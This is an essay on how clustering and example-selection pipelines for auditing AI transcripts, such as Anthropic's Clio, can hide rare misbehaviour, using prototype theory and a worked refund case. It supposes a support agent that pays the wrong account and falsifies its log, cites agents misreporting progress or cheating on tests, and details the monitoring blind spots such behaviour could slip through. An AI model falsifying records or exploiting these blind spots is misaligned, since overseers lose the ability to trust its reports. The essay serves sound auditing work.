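# Showing auditors typical examples of clustered AI behaviour: what prototype theory predicts about the rare cases left out

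## Why auditors are shown typical examples, and what prototype theory says

An auditor is a person who judges from an AI model's outputs whether its behaviour is acceptable. Auditors work mostly from transcripts. A transcript records one conversation or task: the instructions the model received, its replies and, if it can operate other software, the commands it gave and their results. A widely used model produces far more transcripts than anyone can read, so the auditor sees a selection. One way to make the selection is to have an algorithm sort the transcripts into clusters, which are groups of similar transcripts, and then to show the auditor a few representative members of each.

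Prototype theory, which grew out of Eleanor Rosch's work at Berkeley in the 1970s, explains what makes some members of a category more typical than others, and what people do faster or more readily with the typical ones. It concerns categories like bird, fruit and furniture. The categories in an audit differ from these, but showing auditors typical examples relies on habits of mind that Rosch and later psychologists measured.

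### More transcripts than anyone can read

The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes tests of agents, AI models that use tools and work through a task on their own. These tests yield thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. In one case study, agents built on nine models made 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. The usual way to summarise the results is a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. But agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions, misreport their progress or leave out important information. One agent in the case study refused the task in 10% of its attempts, which a pass rate simply counts as failures.

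Companies that serve the public have more material to review. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes millions of messages a day, more than any team of people could usefully analyse. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also describes reading everything as impractical once a collection is large, and suggests sampling.

Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models, shows how the sorting works. A language model first reads each conversation and notes some attribute of it, such as its topic. A second model turns the note into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. (*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, describes this model as a sentence transformer.) The k-means algorithm then starts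 from a fixed number of centres and assigns each conversation to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average of its conversations and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Finally, a language model reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a summary.

The analyst at the end of this chain reads titles rather than conversations, to protect users' privacy. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups each study roughly 250,000 conversations with the tool, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups saw only categories and percentages. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could lead to categories that misrepresented the conversations, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations themselves. An auditor with access to the transcripts can check a few from each cluster against its label. Somebody,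 or some rule, has to choose these displayed examples, and the natural choice is the ones most typical of the cluster.

### The refund case

Suppose a company has 20,000 transcripts of a customer-support agent, which an algorithm has sorted into 40 clusters. The display shows five examples per cluster, so the auditor reads 200 transcripts, or 1% of the total. One cluster contains 2,000 transcripts about refunds, which fall into four groups.

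| Group | Transcripts | Share of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refunds | 1,836 | 91.8% |
| Payment disputes | 100 | 5.0% |
| Harmless oddities | 60 | 3.0% |
| Agent pays the wrong account and falsifies the log | 4 | 0.2% |

The auditor knows none of this and sees only a label such as "refund requests", the number 2,000 and five transcripts. The 60 oddities and the 4 dangerous transcripts are all tail cases, meaning transcripts that show behaviour rare in their cluster. Most tail cases in the refund cluster are harmless, which is part of the difficulty.

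Real embeddings give a graded similarity for every pair of texts, but the refund case uses only three values so that the arithmetic can be done by hand. Every transcript has similarity 1 with itself. Two different ordinary refunds have similarity 0.5, and so do two different payment disputes. All other pairs have similarity 0, including an ordinary refund paired with a dispute and a harmless oddity paired with any other transcript.

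The 4 dangerous transcripts come in two versions. In the isolated version, each has similarity 0 with every other transcript, including the other three, as might happen if the conversations had strange wording and steps. In the look-alike version, each conversation reads like any other refund, and only the account number and the log entry are wrong. Each of the four then has similarity 0.5 with every ordinary refund and with the other three. Which version an auditor faces depends on what the embedding captures. If it represents only the topic, as it can in Clio, it captures the request for a refund but may not capture where the money went.

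### Typicality

According to *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975), most earlier work on categories treated a category as a bounded set. An item belonged if it had the defining features, and every member belonged fully and equally. Rosch proposed instead that many categories have an internal order, with the clearest cases at the centre and poorer examples further out.

Her evidence began with a rating task. People see the name of a category and a list of members, and rate on a seven-point scale how well each member fits their idea or image of the category. The instructions explain that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, and that this has nothing to do with which dog one would rather own. These ratings measure typicality, which is how good an example of its category people judge a member to be.

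*Principles of Categorization* (Rosch, 1978) reported that people agree overwhelmingly in such judgments, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. An individual's judgments are less stable than this agreement suggests. *Concepts as Prototypes* (Hampton, 2006) described a study in which people ranked nine members of each of eight categories by typicality, twice, a week apart. The median correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.77. The four members at the top of the list kept their exact rank with probability 0.33, compared with 0.27 for the four at the bottom, so people ranked the most typical members only slightly more consistently than the least typical.

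How typical an item is of a category is a separate question from whether it belongs. A penguin is an atypical bird, but it is still a bird. Some categories do have blurred edges. In an experiment by McCloskey and Glucksberg that Hampton reviews, people sorted items into categories twice, some weeks apart, and changed their minds about the atypical ones as much as 25% of the time. But Armstrong and the Gleitmans showed in 1983 that people will even rate how typical an odd number is, although every whole number is either odd or even. A typicality rating alone therefore doesn't prove that membership comes in degrees. In the refund cluster, the algorithm has assigned all 2,000 transcripts to the category, so only their typicality varies.

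Typicality predicts how people perform on other tasks besides rating examples. When people judge as quickly as they can whether a statement like "a robin is a bird" is true, they confirm typical members faster than atypical ones. Rosch found that this difference was larger in ten-year-olds than in adults. People also tend to name typical members first when asked to list members of a category.

Hampton tested whether people answer faster for typical members only because they have met words such as "robin" and "bird" together more often. He compared typical birds (nightingale, swift, dove) with atypical ones (ostrich, penguin, emu) that people name equally often when asked for birds. He also compared birds that people name often (eagle, hawk, duck) with equally typical birds that they name less often (cuckoo, peacock, turkey). Making the task harder by adding tempting wrong items, such as "bat"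 for bird, widened the gap between typical and atypical members but left the gap between often-named and seldom-named members unchanged. A warm-up task on the same words had the reverse effect. Typicality and association therefore affect answers separately, and typicality reflects a comparison between the item and what the person knows about the category in general.

### Why a typical member is worth showing

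Rosch's 1978 chapter is based on two principles. The first, cognitive economy, is that people want their categories to provide as much information as possible for as little effort as possible. These aims conflict. Fine categories let a person predict many properties from knowing one, but there are many such categories to keep track of, and there is no benefit in separating things whose differences do not matter for the purpose at hand.

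The second principle, perceived world structure, is that attributes tend to occur together. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. Rosch said "perceived" because the attributes a creature notices depend on its senses and needs. Dogs, for instance, perceive structure in smells that people cannot detect. She also came to doubt that attributes exist before the category does. Her subjects had listed "large" as an attribute of a piano, which is true compared with other furniture but not compared with a building.

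Together, the principles explain why one would show a typical member at all. Attributes come in bundles rather than at random, so a person who sees one member with most of the bundle can predict much about the others. An auditor with five examples for 2,000 transcripts needs to make such predictions. But predicting this way means ignoring differences between members, which is harmless only when those differences are irrelevant to the purpose. By most measures, two refund transcripts differ only slightly if the money went to the right account in one and the wrong account in the other, but this is the difference that matters to the auditor.

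Rosch also briefly mentions the risk that people who know certain attributes go together will exaggerate how closely. They may then think that what is true of many members of a category is true of all of them.

### How Rosch and Mervis measured family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis based their account of typicality on an idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that the things a word refers to need not all share a common feature. They may be linked like the members of a family, each sharing something with some of the others. In the simplest pattern, four items have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, so each item shares a feature with the next but no feature is common to all four. Rosch and Mervis defined family resemblance as the extent to which a member shares attributes with the other members of its category. They hypothesised that people find the members with the most family resemblance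 the most typical.

To test it, they chose six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 members of each, ranging from good examples to poor ones. They gave each of 400 students six items, one from each category, and a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Twenty students covered each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false. Where an attribute listed for one member was plainly true of another, the judges credited it to both.

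Each attribute gets a weight equal to the number of members that have it, from 1 to 20. A member's family-resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. Counting the attributes the member shares with each member of the category, itself included, and adding up the counts gives the same score.

Rosch and Mervis ranked the 20 members of each category by this score and again by typicality ratings from earlier work. The second column below gives the correlation between the two rankings. The other two give the number of attributes that the five most typical members all share, and the number that the five least typical all share.

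| Category | Correlation of score with typicality | Shared by the five most typical | Shared by the five least typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

The correlations are very high for psychology. They hardly changed when Rosch and Mervis used the logarithm of each weight, which they tried because the step from 1 member to 2 might not matter as much as the step from 18 to 19. But these are correlations across existing categories, so they cannot show that overlap causes typicality.

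The two right-hand columns matter more for an audit. Four of the categories had only one attribute that all 20 members shared, and two had none. Yet the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common. Rosch and Mervis connected this with what they often heard from their subjects and from audiences for the work, who felt sure that the members of a category share many features even when they could not name one without a counterexample. If people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, they would be expected to have this "illusion of common elements", because the best examples do share many attributes. An auditor who sees five typical refunds on a screen could form the same illusion without having to imagine the examples.

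Rosch and Mervis, working with colleagues at Stanford, also had 15 people per category rate the similarity of every pair of members in five of the categories. They then used a scaling program to place the members in a space where similar ones lie close together. Members with higher family-resemblance scores, which came from the attribute lists, tended to lie nearer the centre, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.95. This supports the common practice of using the transcript nearest a cluster's centre as its prototype, but only indirectly, because their space came from human judgments of similarity and an embedding comes from a model.

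### A score worked by hand

Rosch and Mervis made up categories of letter strings to find out whether overlap can produce typicality. One category has six members: JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. Each string after the first drops the first letter of the previous string and adds a new letter at the end.

The weight of a letter is the number of strings that contain it, and a string's score is the sum of its letters' weights. J occurs in one string, X in two, P in three, H in four and M in five, so JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Q occurs in five strings and B in four, so PHMQB, in the middle of the set, scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 21. In order, the six strings score 15, 19, 21, 21, 19 and 15. Adding up the letters a string shares with each string in the set, including itself, gives the same score. For JXPHM, that is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15.

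Students learned to tell the members of such a category from those of a second category that shared no letters with it. They saw the letters of each string in scrambled order, so the staircase was not visible. After learning the categories, they did 15 more trials, answering as fast as they could, and then ranked the strings by how well each fitted their idea of the category.

| Score of the string | Errors while learning | Response time | Typicality rank (higher is more typical) |
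|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2.8 | 560 ms | 5.0 |
| 19 | 4.4 | 617 ms | 3.4 |
| 15 | 5.5 | 692 ms | 2.1 |

In a control category, all six strings had the same score, 12, and none of the three measures differed reliably between strings. Because the experimenters created the overlap and the students had never seen the strings before, the experiment is much better evidence of cause than the lists of fruit and furniture. The groups were small, with 30 students across three kinds of category, but the same pattern appeared in another kind with a lopsided structure.

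The letters also show how the illusion of common elements can arise. Someone who sees only the two most typical strings, PHMQB and HMQBL, could reasonably guess that the four letters they share, H, M, Q and B, define the category, but none of these letters occurs in all six strings. Four of the ten letters in use, J, X, F and S, appear in neither example. The strings at the ends, JXPHM and QBLFS, share no letters even though they belong to the same category.

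A typical member also shares little with neighbouring categories. The more typical people rated a picture of a chair or car, the fewer attributes it tended to share with things like sofas and stools, or trucks and buses (the correlations were −0.67 for chairs and −0.86 for cars). Rosch and Mervis found the same with letter strings. They took the control strings, which had all been equally typical, and taught them alongside a second category that contained some of the same letters. The strings with the least overlap then drew 7.1 errors on average and had a typicality of 5.3, while those with the most drew 12.6 errors and had a typicality of 1.8. In everyday categories, similarity to other members and difference from neighbouring categories go together. A rule that picks the transcript nearest the centre of its own cluster uses only the similarity, so it could choose a refund transcript that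 would pass equally well for a billing question from a neighbouring cluster.

### What Rosch did not claim

Rosch warned in 1978 against concluding that people carry a prototype in their heads and compare everything with it, and Hampton reads her as doubting that they do. She called "the prototype" a "convenient grammatical fiction" for judgments about degrees of typicality. The findings rule out some accounts, such as any on which people confirm good and bad examples equally fast, but they do not settle how people store a category, how they learn it or what steps they follow in using it. Exemplar models, on which people compare a new item with remembered cases and keep no average, predict much the same effects. Typicality ratings also reflect both what a member resembles and how well it serves the category's purpose.

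Auditors can leave open the question of how people store categories. They rely only on the findings that people recognise typical members quickly and find them representative, which hold whichever account is right. But another part of Rosch's warning does apply to audits, which is that a literal single prototype exists, in her view, only in some artificial categories where an experimenter has defined one. A cluster with a computed centre is such a category, and the transcript nearest the centre is a particular example that an auditor can be shown. Hampton points out that a particular example lacks the range of a general idea. A person's general idea of an apple allows for red, green, brown and yellow, but any particular apple has only its own colour. Similarly, a transcript of a refund shows money going to one account through one sequence of steps, so the auditor has to learn from another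 source how refunds can vary.

Rosch cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's definition of a category's prototype as the member with the highest summed similarity to all members, including itself. This is the family-resemblance score with similarities in place of shared attributes. In the isolated version of the refund case, an ordinary refund has similarity 1 with itself and 0.5 with 1,835 others, for a total of 918.5. A payment dispute scores 50.5. A harmless oddity scores 1, and so does a transcript in which the agent pays the wrong account and falsifies the log. If the display shows the five highest-scoring transcripts, all five are ordinary refunds.

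In the look-alike version, the four dangerous transcripts score 920.5, the same as every ordinary refund. By this measure they are as typical as anything in the cluster, so one would reach the display only by luck. In the isolated version, an ordinary refund is informative because it resembles most of the cluster, 1,835 of the 1,999 other transcripts, but it is unclear what an auditor can conclude from it about the 164 it does not resemble.

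## Grouping the outputs: what disappears before any example is chosen

In the look-alike version of the refund case, the four transcripts in which the agent pays the wrong account have embeddings like those of ordinary refunds. The prompts and settings that Tamkin and colleagues published for Clio show how that could happen. Their documentation is detailed enough to trace the four transcripts through the pipeline, which could lose them at any step.

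### One question and a short answer

For each conversation, a language model answers a fixed question. Much of the published analysis uses the question "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" The answer is at most two sentences long, and the model is told to leave out proper nouns and personal details such as names and email addresses. The embedding represents only this answer, so anything missing from it does not affect the grouping.

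For an ordinary refund, the answer might be "The task is to refund a customer for a returned item". The same sentence is also correct for a transcript in which the agent sends the money to the wrong account and falsifies the log, because the customer did ask for a refund. A model that detected the account number would probably omit it as a personal detail. The four transcripts then look alike before any algorithm compares them.

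A different question would group the transcripts differently. If the model had to state whether the payment and the log entry matched the customer's request, and it spotted the mismatch, the four transcripts would get similar answers and land close together. Such questions are hard to word well. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. Some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual.

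A question about behaviour must also allow the answer that nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that Claude, if asked to criticise a conversation, will find something wrong even when it behaved appropriately. The appendix recommends adding a "nothing notable" option, or clustering only the conversations that a separate classifier has flagged.

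The answer can also omit things the question covers. When Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 conversations against their summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. The summary usually kept the more harmful requests, which helps an auditor looking for misuse by customers but not in the refund case, where the agent does the harm after a harmless request.

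Actions late in a long agent session may also have no effect on which cluster the session joins. *TraceDance* (2026), which describes a system for building tests of agent behaviour, follows Clio's method on 10,000 sessions from each of two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. When a session outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. For these sessions, the descriptions used for clustering cover only the conversation before the first such replacement.

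Summaries do help, because they remove details irrelevant to behaviour. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, tested this with a tool that ranks the actions of AI agents for human review. In one test of coding agents, the first confirmed misbehaviour ranked third on average with summaries, and 31st when the tool embedded the raw text. The differences in two other tests were smaller (first against third, and fourth against eighth). Without summaries, actions tend to cluster by the software project they belong to. An auditor should therefore change what the summary records before considering removing it.

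### Why k-means seldom gives a rare behaviour its own cluster

Clio's embedding model turns each answer into 768 numbers, and k-means assigns every answer, without exception, to the nearest of k centres. The algorithm reduces the sum of the squared distances from each answer to its centre. Giving a small group its own centre reduces this sum very little, even if the group is unlike everything else.

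The refund case shows how little a second centre would reduce the total squared distance. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between two transcripts is 2 minus twice their similarity, which is 1 for two ordinary refunds and 2 for two unrelated transcripts. For a cluster of n transcripts, the total squared distance to the centre is n − S/n, where S adds up each member's similarity to every member, itself included. In the isolated version, S is 1,836 × 918.5 + 100 × 50.5 + 64 × 1 = 1,691,480, so the total for the refund cluster is 2,000 − 845.7 = 1,154.3. The table shows how far this total would fall if the cluster had a second centre.

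| Transcripts given the second centre | Fall in the total |
|---|---|
| All 164 that are not ordinary refunds | 103.9 |
| The 100 payment disputes | 92.4 |
| The 4 dangerous transcripts together | 2.7 |
| One dangerous transcript | 1.4 |

Of these options, the best grouping under k-means puts the four dangerous transcripts with the disputes and the harmless oddities. In the look-alike version, giving one dangerous transcript its own centre lowers the total by 0.5, the same as for any ordinary refund.

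A larger k leaves more centres for small groups. Tamkin and colleagues use up to many thousands of clusters, depending on the size of the dataset. They do not publish the number because it could reveal how much coordinated activity can take place without being noticed as a distinct cluster. *TraceDance* uses 20 clusters for session domains and 20 for task types, so a cluster holds at least 500 sessions on average. The refund case averages 500 transcripts per cluster.

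K-means sometimes gives an outlier its own cluster, because it does not compare all possible arrangements and its result depends on where the centres start. In an example from *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), k-means sorted 98 answers from an agent that decides whether to allow access into clusters of 58, 37, 1, 1 and 1. The algorithm had isolated three unusual answers, but the analysis treated them as negligible.

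New behaviours can also disappear into old clusters. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that clusters the individual steps of agents' transcripts, such as messages and commands. The simplest version assigns each new step to the nearest existing cluster centre, so a behaviour that first appears after the clustering gets the label of an older one. Clustering steps does at least separate the payment command from the rest of the conversation, but a command that pays the wrong account may differ from a correct one by only a few digits, which an embedding could easily fail to capture.

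### What the labels leave out

To name a cluster, Clio gives a language model 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and 50 of the closest summaries outside it. In a cluster of 2,000, there is a 9.6% chance that the summaries drawn from inside include at least one of the four dangerous transcripts. Even then, the summary may mention only a refund, and Clio tells the model to write a name of at most ten words that reflects most of the summaries rather than one or two. A label such as "refund requests" would be accurate but would leave out the dangerous transcripts. Anthropic has found that labels can also make a cluster sound worse than its typical member.

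Dar describes a variant in which the model that writes the label receives a small sample from near the cluster's centre. In the isolated version of the refund case, the dangerous transcripts are as far from the centre as any in the cluster, so the model would never receive them.

Clio then groups the clusters into a hierarchy, whose higher levels are necessarily vaguer. In WildChat, for example, one user asks for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real", and another asks how to reduce the load on a graphics processor when training a language model. Both conversations fall under the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An auditor who starts at the top has little reason to open one such category rather than another.

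An average can hide rare cases too. Clio can score each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it is, and these scores agree fairly well with human ones (a rank correlation of 0.84). Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's mean score with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. If the model gave the four dangerous transcripts a 5 and the other 1,996 a 1, the refund cluster's mean would be 1.008. The published chart omits clusters with a mean below 1.75 to keep it readable, so the refund cluster would appear only if at least 375 of its transcripts scored 5 and the rest scored 1. The highest score in each cluster, or a count of the 5s, would have shown that something was wrong.

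### Small clusters, and the runs that keep them

A rare behaviour may form its own cluster, but for most research Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that an uncommon topic might otherwise reveal something about an individual. The 2026 version also merges some clusters that are too small to release, so one published cluster can combine distinct activities. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies.

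People remove clusters as well. Before giving the three outside groups their results, Anthropic's staff reviewed each cluster and removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of them, covering 3.0% to 4.3% of the conversations. Anthropic shared most descriptions of misuse but withheld those that showed how users had got around its safeguards. It also removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions. It told the researchers what it had altered and why, so they could take the gaps into account.

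An auditor inside the company may not face these limits. The safety runs that Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024 used neither the size thresholds nor the step that deletes clusters containing private information. A small number of authorised staff could also trace the results to accounts. One run produced a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic, sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts, which Anthropic removed.

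In the refund case, by contrast, each of the four transcripts is harmful on its own, but four are too few to form a pattern. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare but possibly very consequential behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent. Removing the thresholds restores only the small clusters that the earlier steps formed.

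### What the accuracy figures measured

Clio's best-known accuracy figure comes from 19,476 synthetic conversations, which a language model generated from 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio clustered them without seeing the topics, then matched each cluster to the best-fitting topic. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, the figure was 84%, perhaps partly because the model that wrote them was evasive and some topics overlapped.

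These are good results for sorting by topic. But the topics in the first test averaged 974 conversations each, and a conversation counted as correct wherever it was placed within its topic. In the refund case, a pipeline could score 100% by putting all 20,000 transcripts under the right topic and still leave the four dangerous ones hidden among the refunds.

Tamkin and colleagues also manually checked 5,904 assignments of real conversations to 183 clusters. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. In a cluster of 2,000, that is 60 transcripts, 15 times the number of dangerous ones. The look-alikes would not count among these errors, because each is about a refund.

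In August 2026 Anthropic added that the accuracy figures came from questions about the topic of a conversation. Nobody had validated questions that require Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, so people should not cite the figures in support of clusters based on such questions. An auditor who changes the question to detect wrong payments would need to measure the new question's accuracy.

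### Methods that leave some transcripts out

A density-based method treats a cluster as a region where many items lie close together. HDBSCAN, a widely used one, lets the user set a minimum cluster size and leaves items in sparse regions unassigned. In the isolated version of the refund case, it would ideally find one cluster of ordinary refunds and another of payment disputes, and leave the remaining 64 transcripts unassigned. Four of these 64 (1 in 16) are dangerous, compared with 1 in 500 for the whole cluster. The look-alikes would still be in the cluster of ordinary refunds.

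Experiments suggest that such a list is often much less useful than this. Zhong and colleagues used HDBSCAN to cluster the actions of a comparison group, such as other models on the same tasks. They then ranked the actions of the model under review, starting with those that fitted the clusters worst. In a test where coding agents could cheat by copying the answer from a project's history, a reviewer following the ranking would on average reach the first confirmed misbehaviour at the 4th action, compared with the 6th in random order. On tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, the reviewer would reach it at the 20th action with the ranking and the 91st in random order. In a third test the ranking did worse than random order, at the 87th action compared with the 29th, even though they had used the known answers to choose the best cluster size.

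They think part of the problem is that the ranking cannot tell one-off oddities from a concentrated pattern peculiar to one model. The harmless oddities in the refund case would cause a similar problem. The misbehaviour in the third test was also fairly common, at 2% of the model's actions, ten times the share of dangerous transcripts in the refund cluster. Zhong and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour found in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster with their own method either.

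A language model can group outputs without embeddings. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2026), a model describes the main error in each faulty output. It then takes the descriptions one at a time and either adds each to an existing type or starts a new one. A single case can therefore form its own group, which the final report lists with a count of 1.

Chirkova and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index to compare the results with how people had grouped 297 real errors. A score of 1 means identical groupings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The one-by-one method scored between 0.11 and 0.14 depending on the model, k-means 0.05 and HDBSCAN 0.01. All these scores are low, and the two clustering algorithms used BERT embeddings, an old type. The one-by-one method also needs a test to pick out the faulty outputs first, because the models tended to invent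 errors in correct ones. The company in the refund case has no such test, since the agent's log records the four payments as if nothing were wrong.

### Grouping by which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) defines similarity differently, grouping test tasks mainly by which models fail them. Saban began with 2,664 tasks in mathematics, general knowledge, coding and following instructions, and kept the 1,253 that at least one leading model failed. Each task had a list of 18 numbers showing which of 18 models had passed it, and an embedding of its text that counted for much less. The embedding helped to separate tasks that every model failed, since their lists were identical.

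HDBSCAN then found 25 clusters and left 3.0% of the tasks unassigned. With the text alone, it found 15 clusters and left 45.2% unassigned. For an auditor with 20,000 transcripts, the same shares would leave 600 or 9,040 unassigned, and only the 600 would be practical to read. Most of the clusters also combined tasks from different benchmarks. For instance, some general-knowledge questions fell into the same cluster as coding tasks because the same models failed both.

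The clusters helped describe models that had not been used to form them. Saban used 50 tasks spread across the clusters to rank such a model's weakest areas. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, against 0.34 for 50 random tasks. With 100 tasks, this method no longer did better than sampling from each benchmark (0.74 against 0.76).

Twelve of the models had no results for three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled the gaps with each model's average. The minimum cluster size was 10, so a weakness that showed up in only four tasks could not form a cluster.

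A company could use this method before release by running several models on the same support tasks and scoring each attempt. The method is harder to apply to customer transcripts, where one agent handles each request once. The grouping also depends on what the scoring detects. If the test counts a refund as a success whenever the log records a payment, a payment to the wrong account gets the same score as a correct refund.

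### Checks before choosing examples

The simplest check is to add up the sizes of the clusters and everything the pipeline dropped or left unassigned. The total should be 20,000. In an example from Anthropic, 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, so the remaining one must show high. Anthropic raises this as a privacy concern, but an auditor can use the same subtraction to find out whether transcripts are missing. The auditor should then ask for the dropped transcripts and for any merged clusters as they were before merging. If the list is short, it is worth reading in full.

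Clustering the same data again shows which groups depend on chance. Two runs of Anthropic Insights on the same data give different clusters, and Saban got 23 clusters instead of 25 when he repeated his main analysis. But an overall measure of stability barely reflects rare cases. Saban's clusters agreed almost perfectly when he resampled the tasks (an adjusted Rand index of 0.99), but moving four transcripts out of 20,000 would hardly change such an index. It is better to list the transcripts that are grouped with different transcripts from run to run, using several values of k, and to read a sample of them.

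The auditor can also test a label on the steps farthest from the cluster's centre, where it is most likely to fail. Dar's system can retrieve these steps and report how close together the cluster's steps are. In the isolated version of the refund case, the 64 transcripts farthest from the centre are the 60 harmless oddities and the 4 dangerous ones. Ten chosen at random from these 64 have a 50% chance of including a dangerous one, compared with 2% for ten chosen at random from the whole cluster.

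None of this helps with the look-alikes, because every run uses the same short answers about the customer's request. To find what the summaries omit, the auditor has to compare a sample of them with the full transcripts. If the summaries never mention where the money went, the pipeline needs a second question about the payment, or a program that compares the account numbers directly.

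## Choosing which examples to show

After the transcripts are clustered, a rule has to pick the five from each cluster that the auditor sees. An experiment on another kind of text suggests that this selection can lose more than the clustering does. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) used language models to generate 256 possible criticisms of each of ten research papers and then to cut each set to 32. They measured how many of the issues raised by the papers' human reviewers remained, giving serious issues more weight.

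The full sets contained 79.3% of the weighted issues. Grouping similar criticisms and using the reviews to pick the best one from each cluster would have preserved 75.5%. When language models picked one per cluster without seeing the reviews, they preserved only 40.2% to 44.2%. In 49.2% of the clusters that contained a reviewer's issue, only one criticism captured it, so picking any other lost the issue.

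These percentages depend heavily on which model decides whether two criticisms match. At the same threshold, one model accepted 660 of 45,568 pairs as matches and another accepted 8. The models that made the selections also judged merit, while most rules for choosing which examples to display use only similarity. The refund cluster is a harder case of the same problem because only 4 of its 2,000 transcripts are dangerous.

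### Members nearest the centre

A cluster's medoid is the member with the highest total similarity to the others, which makes it the prototype in Tversky's sense. For embeddings of length 1, it is also the member nearest the centre. In the isolated version of the refund case, the squared distance from the centre is 0.50 for an ordinary refund, 1.37 for a payment dispute and 1.42 for any of the 64 isolated transcripts (the 60 harmless oddities and the 4 dangerous ones). The five transcripts nearest the centre are all ordinary refunds.

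This rule is common. *FLEx* (2026) describes a method that clusters a model's errors and picks the error nearest each cluster's centre to annotate with an explanation. It keeps the next four nearest as backups in case the first is unclear. That works when any clear example of the error will do, but in the refund cluster the backups would also be ordinary refunds.

*ReviewSense* (2025), a paper on turning reviews into advice, instead picks the member with the most neighbours above a similarity threshold. In its comparison, the member nearest the centre was consistently more central, and the results favoured showing several complementary examples over one. In the refund cluster, both rules pick an ordinary refund.

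The transcript nearest the centre of a cluster is the best single guide to one drawn at random from it. Showing the five nearest adds little, because each is chosen without regard to the others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) raises a related concern that members of a minority may learn little about how a model treats them from prototypes drawn mostly from a majority group.

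In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that auditing can start from prototypes because people can quickly compare a prototype with their own idea of the category, and a mismatch prompts closer analysis. This could work well if the agent handled most refunds badly. But the five prototypes in the refund cluster match what an auditor expects of a refund, so there is no mismatch to prompt closer analysis.

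### Random draws

A uniform random draw gives every transcript the same chance of appearing. It is the only rule here that lets auditors estimate directly from the examples how common a behaviour is. When five transcripts are drawn from the refund cluster, all five are ordinary refunds 65% of the time. At least one is a payment dispute 23% of the time, and at least one is a harmless oddity 14% of the time.

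Drawing five transcripts at random gives a 1.0% chance of including at least one dangerous transcript (1 minus the chance that all five come from the other 1,996). Random drawing ignores the embedding, so this chance is the same whether the dangerous transcripts are isolated or look like ordinary refunds. Every other rule in this section does better in one of these two situations than in the other.

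### Spreading the examples out

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) lists k-medoids as one way to find prototypes. This method chooses several medoids together, trying to maximise coverage, which is the average similarity between each transcript and the displayed example most like it.

In the refund cluster, showing one ordinary refund brings the total similarity to 918.5. Adding a payment dispute raises it by 50.5, an isolated transcript by 1, and a second ordinary refund by 0.5. The five examples with the highest coverage are therefore one ordinary refund, one dispute and three isolated transcripts. Their coverage is 0.486, compared with 0.460 for five ordinary refunds. Four of the 64 isolated transcripts are dangerous, so three picked at random include at least one dangerous transcript with probability 1 − (60 × 59 × 58)/(64 × 63 × 62), or 17.9%.

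A small change in the similarities can overturn this result. Suppose the ordinary refunds fall into six subtypes of 306 each, with similarity 0.51 inside a subtype and 0.5 between subtypes. An example from a second subtype then raises the total by 305 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 3.55, which is more than an isolated transcript adds, so k-medoids would show one dispute and four ordinary refunds. Real refunds surely vary by more than this, so an auditor should not count on k-medoids to reach isolated transcripts.

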